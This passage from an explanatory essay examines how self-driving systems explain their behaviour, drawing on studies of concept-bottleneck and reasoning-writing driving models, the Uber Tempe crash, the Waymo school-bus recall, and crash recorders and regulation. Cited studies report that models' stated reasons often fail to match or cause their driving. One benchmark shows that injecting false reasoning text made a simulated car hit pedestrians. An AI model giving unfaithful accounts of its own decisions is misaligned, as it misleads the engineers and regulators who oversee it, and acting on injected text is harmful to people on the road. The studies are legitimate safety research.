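The network often mislabels situations but drives as well as the original, which is odd because R′ has only its eight or ten concept values to rank 146 paths. One likely explanation is leakage, also seen in other concept bottleneck models, where the values carry information beyond the concepts they are meant to represent. The labels also suggest leakage because they describe types of scenario. If all 146 paths in a scenario share the same labels, a perfect classifier would give every path the same values, and R′ could not rank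 them.

Kenny and colleagues argue that low accuracy should be less of a problem in commercial systems, because better planners will separate more concepts without help. They also consider a poorly recognised concept useful. If a classifier can't distinguish red traffic lights from green ones, for example, the planner may not distinguish them either, which could explain why the car fails to stop. The cyclist episode fits this second argument well, but the argument applies better to engineers than to drivers. An engineer can investigate whether the planner or the classifier is at fault, while a driver has only a percentage, and most of the detections behind such percentages were wrong.

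The episode with the parked cars is weaker evidence for the faithfulness claim because it used a different design. The original reward layer stayed in place and the concept classifier ran alongside it, so "close to another vehicle" had no effect on the car's path. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that this version may be less faithful, but defend it as simpler to add to an existing planner and cite evidence that such explanations often work. The driver's prediction did come true, and a post hoc explanation can be useful in this way, but the episode can't show that the concept caused the stop.

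CW-Net also doesn't explain why it assigned a concept. G, H and E are still black boxes, so the screen could report a stopped vehicle beside the cone but not what in the scene had looked like a stopped vehicle. The concepts cover only the planner, so when the emergency system braked for the cyclist, the planner's explanation could not have identified the cause.

The tests on the track changed the scene or the car's position, which affects all the concepts at once. The main design makes a stronger test easy. Engineers could replay the recording of the empty road, set "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero for every path, and check whether the planner drives on. If it still stops, some other value is causing the stop, whatever the screen displays.

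### Cars that give their reasons in words

Tomov contrasts CW-Net with systems that describe their behaviour in ordinary language, whose explanations are easy to understand but may not be accurate. In 2018, a dataset called BDD-X provided a small collection of human-written explanations of drivers' behaviour. In 2023, the British company Wayve introduced LINGO-1, which could comment on a drive and answer questions about it. According to Freethink, expert drivers had recorded commentary for it while driving in the UK, explaining, for example, that they were slowing down because a car was merging into their lane. Wayve hoped LINGO-1 would help its engineers improve its driving system and make passengers more comfortable. But a model trained on such commentary learns what a human driver would say about a scene, which may not be what influenced the car.

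Newer systems, called vision-language-action models, take in camera images and generate reasons in text before they choose a path. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one that first writes a "Chain of Causation", a short sentence linking a driving decision to its cause, such as slowing down because a pedestrian is in the crossing. A second network then produces a path for about the next six seconds. NVIDIA argues that the path should depend directly on the decisions in the text. It reports that, in simulation, the model left the road 35 per cent less often and had 25 per cent fewer close encounters with other road users than a version that produced only paths.

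*Alpamayo-R1* criticises the training text in earlier datasets for giving vague advice to be cautious, naming irrelevant causes such as sunny weather, and citing events that had not yet happened when the driver acted. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer dataset from Motional and the University of California, Los Angeles, with 20,000 20-second clips of unusual driving situations. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the reasons for the car's decisions, and human experts checked them in two stages. Before correction, the experts agreed with 84.7 per cent of the annotations about decisions and 76.1 per cent of those about what would have happened if the car had acted differently.

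Gemini had access to the path the car went on to take when it wrote the reasons. Huang and colleagues accept that the reasons explain observed behaviour in hindsight, and don't claim to have recovered the driver's intentions. A model trained on them learns to produce a sensible reason for a good manoeuvre, which is a different skill from reporting why it chose its own.

Even so, the reasons helped the model learn to drive. Training on all three kinds of annotation (about positions, decisions and alternatives) raised its planning score from 65.0 to 73.1 out of 100, although it wrote no text during the test. When Huang and colleagues trained a version to write out its decision and reasons before choosing a path, it scored 70.2, compared with 70.9 for a similar version that wrote nothing. Writing increased the time for each plan from about 0.2 to 1.7 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car would travel about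 21 metres in the extra 1.5 seconds. These tests compared plans with recorded drives, in which other road users couldn't react to the car, so the effect in traffic could differ.

NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (November 2026) introduces the company's newest small model, Alpamayo 2 Edge, which avoids much of the delay. It writes reasons only when needed and takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to go from images to a path. A second model, AlpaJudge, scores the quality of the reasons, and developers can use the scores as rewards in training. Doing so could make the reasons more plausible without making them more faithful.

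A car doesn't seem to need to reason in words to drive well. Also in November 2026, KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* reported that a camera-only driving model with 68 million parameters had beaten Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in the AlpaSim simulator. The team trained it in under a day on a single machine with eight processors, using about 1,800 hours of public driving data. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of written reasons, because the models differ in many other ways. But it does weaken the argument that written reasons are necessary for good driving, so the case for them depends more on their value as explanations.

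### Whether the words cause the driving

The written reasoning explains the driving only if the path depends on it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) sets a strict standard, under which a model is mechanistically faithful only if the images affect the action solely through that reasoning. Alpamayo's design doesn't ensure this. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the network that produces the path can use the model's stored information about the images as well as the text, so it could produce the path without using the text.

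Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested the connection between a model's stated reasons and its path. They kept the images the same but replaced the reasons with contradictory ones, such as changing "nudge left" to "nudge right". They measured how far the path moved and subtracted the movement caused by a harmless rewording. For comparison, they also blanked out the cameras.

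Giving the driving model Alpamayo 1.5 contradictory reasons moved its path by at most 0.64 metres on average, about 19 per cent of the effect of blanking the cameras. Deleting the reasons had no more effect than rewording them. Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, were affected more by missing or meaningless text than by text with the opposite meaning, so the content of their reasons seems to have mattered little.

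Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited reasons matched the car's direction. When Alpamayo 1.5's reason described a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than guessing. AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202. The measure is crude for small movements, because a car that nudges left around a parked truck and then returns to its lane may not end up on the left. Even close agreement between reasons and driving doesn't show that the reasons caused the driving, since changing the meaning of AutoVLA's reasons had little effect.

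Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, found similar gaps in rare situations such as accidents and road closures. Across ten models, at least one action described in the text was missing from the path in 50 to 97 per cent of scenarios. The test is demanding because every stated steering and speed change had to match. Alpamayo 2, which planned best, matched completely in 14 per cent of scenarios. Hiding the text from the part of the model that produces the path changed its planning score from 5.06 to 5.10 out of 10, which is within the normal variation between runs.

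For all but the two Alpamayo models out of ten, a simple program that carried out the actions in the model's text drove better than the model's own path. Wagner and colleagues therefore consider the text more trustworthy for audits than people assume. That holds if an auditor wants to know what the car should have done, but a better plan that the car didn't follow does little to explain why it did something else.

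There is also evidence that a model's stated reasons can strongly affect how it drives. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uber, inserted false reasons into models as they drove in the CARLA simulator. On an empty road, text about a car ahead made Alpamayo 1.5 travel 20.1 metres less than usual in the first 5.9 seconds. With a pedestrian near the kerb and inserted text saying the road was clear, it hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it had always stopped without the false text. With the pedestrian in the middle of the lane, it crashed in three of four trials. With a stopped car in the lane, the false text had no effect.

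Text also changed ORION's predicted path, regardless of the text's meaning. One passage from ORION's reasoning shortened the path by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in random order had almost the same effect, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened the path by 0.85 metres. Yet ORION's statements had agreed with its driving more often than Alpamayo's statements had agreed with Alpamayo's driving.

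These findings are compatible. If the images already show a pedestrian, deleting a sentence about the pedestrian removes nothing the model needs. A false sentence gives it conflicting information, which may override the images when the visual evidence is weak. CARLA's artificial images were unfamiliar to Alpamayo, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of the effects they measured as an upper bound. Together, the experiments suggest that Alpamayo 1.5's words influence its driving but are usually only part of the cause, and the driver can't tell how much the words contribute.

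Nguyen and colleagues point out that a car which follows its written reasons closely will also follow the wrong ones, as the simulated pedestrian crashes demonstrate. Loosening the link between the text and the car's path reduces the harm from such errors, but it also makes the text a poorer explanation of the path.

In *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), models that were better at answering questions about causes were no more likely to choose accurate paths. The benchmark tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about real traffic scenes, including whether a visible object affected the car and what would have happened if a light had been red. The best model answered 70.6 per cent correctly, compared with about 46 per cent for guessing.

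### Explanations during a journey

Even a faithful explanation may come too late for a driver to use. The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that CW-Net's project page describes it as a proof of concept and says drivers needed time to interpret the percentages. It also says displays in production cars must avoid distracting people. If a driver looks at the screen for two seconds at 50 km/h, the car travels 28 metres. The online participants could give the screen their full attention, and nobody measured whether explanations made them take control sooner or more safely.

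Drivers might benefit more from getting the same information before they set off. If engineers have learned that a car brakes beside parked vehicles or that its planner ignores cyclists, they can fix the fault or tell drivers about it. Either way, the driver doesn't have to diagnose the planner while watching the road. Telling drivers about a fault in advance is similar to telling doctors where an AI system tends to fail.

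A short message such as "stopping for a pedestrian" may be enough for a passenger to make sense of a normal stop, and she can often check it by looking out of the window. Abnormal stops are harder to make sense of. On one simulated suburban road, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four of Nguyen and colleagues' trials while its text referred to speed bumps and animals that weren't there. When the researchers replaced the text with an instruction to accelerate, the car completed the route every time. The false reasons had helped to keep the car stationary, so an engineer could use them to find the fault in the model. A passenger could see that there was no animal in front of the car, but would still need someone else to get it moving.

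## Finding out why a self-driving car failed

A crash investigator may have months to work out what a self-driving car was doing, while someone inside the car has seconds. An investigator, regulator or court usually wants to know what happened, what in the system caused it, whether a different design would have avoided the harm, and who decided on the design. Investigators can often learn what happened from recordings. To find the cause, they need to know how the software reached its output, and to test another design they usually need a simulation. They can learn who made the design decisions only from company records and interviews.

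### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and one employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is still one of the most detailed public accounts of a self-driving car's failure.

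Uber's system was modular. It detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and labelled each one as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted where the object would go and planned the car's path. Because the system recorded the labels and predictions, the NTSB could reconstruct the last few seconds before the crash. The final column of this table is a separate calculation, based on the recorded speeds, of the steady braking needed to stop the car before the point of impact. The system could brake at no more than 7 m/s².

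| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Braking needed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | 1.8 |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving | 2.0 |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving | 2.5 |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | 2.6 |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the next lane | 2.7 to 3.8 |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving | 4.0 |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | 4.2 |
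| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane | 6.8 |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 8.4 |

The system detected the woman when she was about 107 metres away, early enough to stop gently, but it never labelled her as a pedestrian because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It also discarded an object's tracking history whenever it changed the object's label.

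Suppose a person is six metres to the left of the car's path and walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second. The system can calculate her speed from her earlier positions and predict that she will reach the car's path in four seconds. Without those positions, it can't calculate her speed, so it predicts that she will stay where she is. In Tempe, the system restarted this calculation each time it changed the label. When it kept a label long enough to build up some history, it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane, not across it.

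With 1.5 seconds left, the system planned to steer around the object. With 1.2 seconds left, it could no longer do so, and it detected an emergency. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such cases, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. It did not warn the operator when the wait began. After that second, the system still could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, and its design did not let it brake hard just to make a collision less severe. It sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

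The one-second wait was probably not the decisive fault, because the system also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s³. A rough calculation suggests that even if the car had started to brake at once, it would still have reached her at 30 to 35 mph, or a little over 20 mph with the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber later adopted. To stop in time, the system needed to predict her path at least a second or two earlier.

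### The operator and the company

The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Video from inside the car showed the operator looking down for about five of the last six seconds. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the driving system's tablet. But streaming records showed that a television programme had been playing on her account throughout the trip, and the tablet's log showed no interaction near the time of the crash. Investigators have to check a person's account of her own behaviour against other evidence because it can be unfaithful too.

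Uber's decisions had made this kind of inattention more dangerous. In autumn 2017 it cut the operators in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the videos. Its self-driving division had no safety department and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing. Uber had also set the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands.

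The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with the woman's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

Both companies simulated the crash with other designs. Volvo tried 20 variations of the woman's movements with its own braking system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber used its software from September 2018. It recognised her at about 88 metres and predicted that she would cross, so the car braked more than four seconds before the original time of impact and avoided her. Both companies had an interest in these results. Volvo assumed that its sensors would work perfectly, and Uber had developed the later software knowing what had gone wrong. Still, the simulations identify particular design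 choices that would probably have saved her life.

The investigators relied on logs, video, phone records, interviews, tests at the site and simulations. They did not need saliency maps or any other explanation method, because they could read the data passed between the system's parts. The log doesn't show what in the lidar data made the label change from "vehicle" to "other". An engineer improving the classifier might use attribution to find out. The NTSB did not need to know, because a safer system would have kept the tracking history even when a label was wrong.

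A good account of a crash doesn't ensure that anyone faces consequences. The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. In March 2019, before the report appeared, an Arizona prosecutor decided there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, cars operated by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, repeatedly failed to do so. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). In the incident that prompted the investigation, a car came out of a side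 street, passed close to children getting off a bus, and turned left around the front of the bus.

Waymo gave its explanation when it recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles that December. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct "priority vehicles", which include school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on. Waymo's engineers identified this behaviour in October. By 17 November, Waymo had updated every affected car so that staying still for a school bus took precedence over getting out of the way. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

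This explanation is useful because it identifies the feature, the release and the conflict between two rules. An engineer could use it to write a test, and a regulator could ask for the results. But Waymo doesn't say why the new predictions made a car treat itself as an obstacle to a bus that had stopped, or why its pre-release tests missed the problem. The account is also Waymo's own, and the recall report includes none of the logs behind it.

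Cars continued to pass stopped buses after the update. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) describes one case in Austin, Texas. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. It sent the company's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus.

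This seems to be a different failure from the one in the recall, because the car stopped and then acted on a wrong answer from a person. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. Its preliminary report doesn't explain why the agent answered "No" or, if the software had detected the flashing lights and extended stop arms, why it let one answer override them.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall solved the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the update was complete. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that NHTSA will assess the update and look for the causes of the later incidents. Nobody outside the company can yet say how many of these had the original cause, involved remote staff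 or had some other cause.

The timing alone doesn't prove that the update failed. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, while NHTSA opened its query almost a year later. Suppose there were ten incidents a month for two months before the update and three a month for nine school months afterwards. Most incidents (27 out of 47) would come after the update, even though it had reduced the monthly number by 70 per cent. To judge the update, the public would need to know how many incidents there were and how often cars encountered stopped buses. NHTSA has asked Waymo for both numbers, but the total number of incidents is confidential in the agency's filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March, which is encouraging,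 but a car can pass a stopped bus without anyone issuing a citation.

### What the regulator asked for

In December 2025, NHTSA sent Waymo *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which asks for video of each incident, normally starting at least 30 seconds beforehand. Alongside the video, NHTSA asks for the paths the car planned, the movements it predicted for other road users, and everyone's speed. It also asks for "a brief explanation" of the decision-making behind each collision or possible violation. If the video doesn't make the car's behaviour fully interpretable, Waymo has to add views of whatever else in perception or planning influenced that behaviour.

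Other questions are about people and procedures, such as when remote staff may tell a car to proceed, which tests the company ran, and why it changed its software. A company that doesn't answer fully can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day. This duty to answer, backed by penalties, comes close to accountability as Bovens defines it.

The school district in Austin had documented 19 incidents of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that in one of them a student was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets when children were travelling to and from school, and Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, emailed the company to ask whether it had done so. Stopping the cars at those times would have protected the children even if nobody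 knew why the cars were passing buses.

### Whether a good safety record is enough

Supporters of driverless cars can argue that explanations matter less than results. On this view, the public is entitled to safe cars, crash rates measure how safe they are, and the best driverless cars crash much less often than human drivers do. Requiring explanations might then delay a technology that saves lives. Shah and London make a similar argument about medicines.

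The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less is strong. By the end of June 2026 they had driven about 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo estimates that they had 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 95 per cent. That implies about three such crashes instead of 58. Chance has a large effect on such a small number, but if the estimate for human drivers is right, the reduction is probably between 85 and 99 per cent. For all crashes causing injury, Waymo puts the reduction at 82 per cent.

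These are the company's own figures, but insurance claims are consistent with them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury than for human drivers. The reductions were almost as large when Waymo was compared with people driving the newest cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) discusses an earlier analysis of crash reports, which found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

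There is much less evidence about deaths. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so we would expect only about three in 271 million miles of average driving. We also can't infer much about one company's system from another's record. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the open-source system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a test track. The system had only six of the 14 driving skills assessed and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver.

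The claim that crash rates measure the cars' safety is weaker. Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus fault, so its crash figures would have been no better if the cars had stopped correctly every time. A defender could rightly reply that regulators should also count traffic violations and near misses. The Austin district established that there was a problem by counting, but Waymo's engineers could not tell from the count that a rule about priority vehicles was responsible.

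A safety record also describes software that the company may since have replaced. Waymo's cars had already driven many millions of miles when the August 2025 release introduced the school bus fault. Waymo's figures imply about one serious crash per 90 million miles. In early 2026 its cars were driving roughly 16 million miles a month, which works out to one serious crash every five or six months. If an update made such crashes ten times as common, there would be nearly two a month, and the company might need a month or two to be sure of the increase. Testing before release can shorten this delay, but only for situations that the testers have thought of.

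Faulty software also differs from a bad driver because a whole fleet shares it. One person misjudging a school bus doesn't make other drivers more likely to do the same, but if a Waymo car does so because of a software rule, thousands of others may repeat the mistake. Finding the cause of a single incident can therefore prevent many more. Waymo has an excellent overall record, but after problems around construction zones in 2026, it restricted freeway driving until it could identify and address the root causes, according to NHTSA (2026). It began to lift the restriction on 25 June, after it had started updating its software.

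The idea that the public is entitled only to safety leaves out the people a car injures. A cyclist with a broken leg gains nothing from the crashes that other people avoided. She may want compensation and to know whether the company could have prevented the crash. A court can question and punish human drivers, even though they often can't explain their mistakes either. When there is no driver, the company has to answer for the crash instead.

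A good record therefore seems enough to justify letting a car drive without an explanation for every manoeuvre. After a serious failure, the company should also have to find the cause and let a regulator check its explanation. If the cause remains unknown, the company can restrict its cars to places where the failure can't happen, as Waymo did with freeways.

### What an end-to-end network leaves to read

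Much of the Tempe account depended on the system's modular design. If Uber had used a single network to turn sensor data directly into a path, investigators would have had the video, the lidar data and the path the car chose, but no changing labels or discarded tracking history. They could still have learned that the operator was watching television, that Uber had removed the second operator, and that the Volvo's brakes could have helped. But they would have found it much harder to explain the software's part in the crash.

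Investigators could learn more by rerunning the network on edited versions of the recorded sensor data. They could remove the bicycle, move the woman to a crosswalk, change night to day, or give her a different coat, and see whether the car braked earlier. If only the crosswalk made a difference, they would have good evidence that the network had learned to rely on crosswalks to recognize pedestrians. This is the same kind of test as swapping the side markers on an X-ray. Testing the car this way requires the exact version of the software, complete sensor recordings, and edits realistic enough that flaws in the editing don't change the network's output.

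Explanation methods could suggest which edits to try. But the car's path may not depend on the objects the network lists or the reasons it writes, and sparse features were a poor guide to braking in Gagvani and colleagues' tests. An investigator should treat all three as leads until a replay confirms them.

Separate safety systems would remain readable however the main network was designed. In the Concept-Wrapper Network tests, for instance, engineers could tell that an emergency system, not the planner, had braked for the cyclist.

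Other researchers have tried to define when a machine causes harm intentionally. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes measures of agency and intention, and uses them to analyse, after an accident, how an agent behaved and what might have happened in altered versions of the scene. These measures might help distinguish a car that could not avoid a collision from one that did little to avoid it, but they would not identify who in the company had accepted the risk.

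In its questions to Waymo, NHTSA assumed that a company can show a car's predictions and planned paths. A company with an end-to-end network could supply the path, but might have no separate predictions to show. A regulator could instead specify replays and ask for the results, or require the company to keep the network available so that independent engineers can run the replays.

### Recorders and the ethical black box

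Most cars already carry an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data around a crash. US rules don't require one, but they specify what any installed recorder must save, including speed, braking and seat belt use. A rule adopted in December 2024 extends the period recorded before a crash from five seconds to 20. The EU has required recorders in all new cars since July 2024, and it allows national authorities to use the data only for accident research and analysis. Event data recorders usually start saving when the car's speed changes abruptly, so hitting a pedestrian may not trigger them.

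UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, requires a second device that records whether the driver or the system was in control. It stores the times when the system switched on or off, signalled the driver to take over, or began an emergency manoeuvre. A court could use these records to test a driver's claim that the system was in control. Neither device records what the system detected or why it chose its path.

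Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a more ambitious recorder in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017). They argued that robots and autonomous vehicles should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant information about the system's internal state. Investigators could use it to find out how and why a machine had caused an accident. (The name is slightly confusing, since this black box exists to make another one easier to understand.)

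| Record | What it contains | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | Speed, braking, seat belts and airbags around the time of a crash | How the car moved |
| Driving-mode recorder | Times when automated driving started, stopped or requested a takeover | Whether a person or the system was driving |
| Uber's log in Tempe | Sensor data, labels, predictions and plans | Which part of the system failed |
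| Ethical black box | Sensor data and the system's internal state | Potentially, which part failed in any make of vehicle |

Uber's log already did much of what Winfield and Jirotka wanted, but Uber had designed it and supplied the data to investigators. A standard recorder would prevent a company from deciding after a crash which data to say it had saved. Storing every activation of an end-to-end network would take a lot of space, and most investigators would learn little from them. Storing the sensor data and software version would be more useful, because engineers could recalculate the activations from them. But continuous video of streets and passengers creates a privacy problem, so a law requiring such recorders would have to limit how long companies keep the data and who may see it.

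### What vehicle law requires

In the US, NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. They must report the more serious ones, such as those that injure a pedestrian, within five days. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on 28 January, according to NHTSA (2026). The order covers crashes, so a car that passes a school bus without hitting anything may not appear in the reports. It also doesn't require the company to explain how its software reached a decision. NHTSA has to request that separately, as it did in the school bus case.

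Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is clearer about who is accountable. Before the government authorises a car as self-driving, a company must take responsibility for how it drives. The person in the driver's seat is then generally immune from prosecution for the car's driving while the system is in control. The Act aims for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's comparison. Companies commit an offence if they withhold safety information or give false information, and senior managers can be personally liable. The Act also creates inspectors who can investigate incidents to reduce future risks but, like the NTSB, do not establish blame. The government planned to bring the full system into force in 2027.

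Under a 2018 law, an insurer in Great Britain must compensate people injured by an insured car that was driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The injured person doesn't have to find the fault in the software, but she may never learn what it was.

In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation covering automated driving systems in general and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote that June. The draft requires a manufacturer to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system poses no unreasonable risk. Authorities check the company's safety management and test the vehicle, and the manufacturer has to monitor its cars on the road and report safety problems. These requirements would have exposed several of Uber's failings, including its lack of a safety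 plan. The draft doesn't require the car to be interpretable, although a manufacturer that understands its system should find the safety case easier to write.

The EU AI Act has little direct effect on how cars drive. It currently exempts vehicles covered by the EU's type-approval rules from most of its requirements for high-risk systems, though the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. The Act's rules on transparency and human oversight therefore don't apply directly to a car's planner, and neither does its right to an explanation. A cyclist injured by a driverless car in the EU would have to rely mainly on national traffic law and the new product liability directive, under which a court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence.
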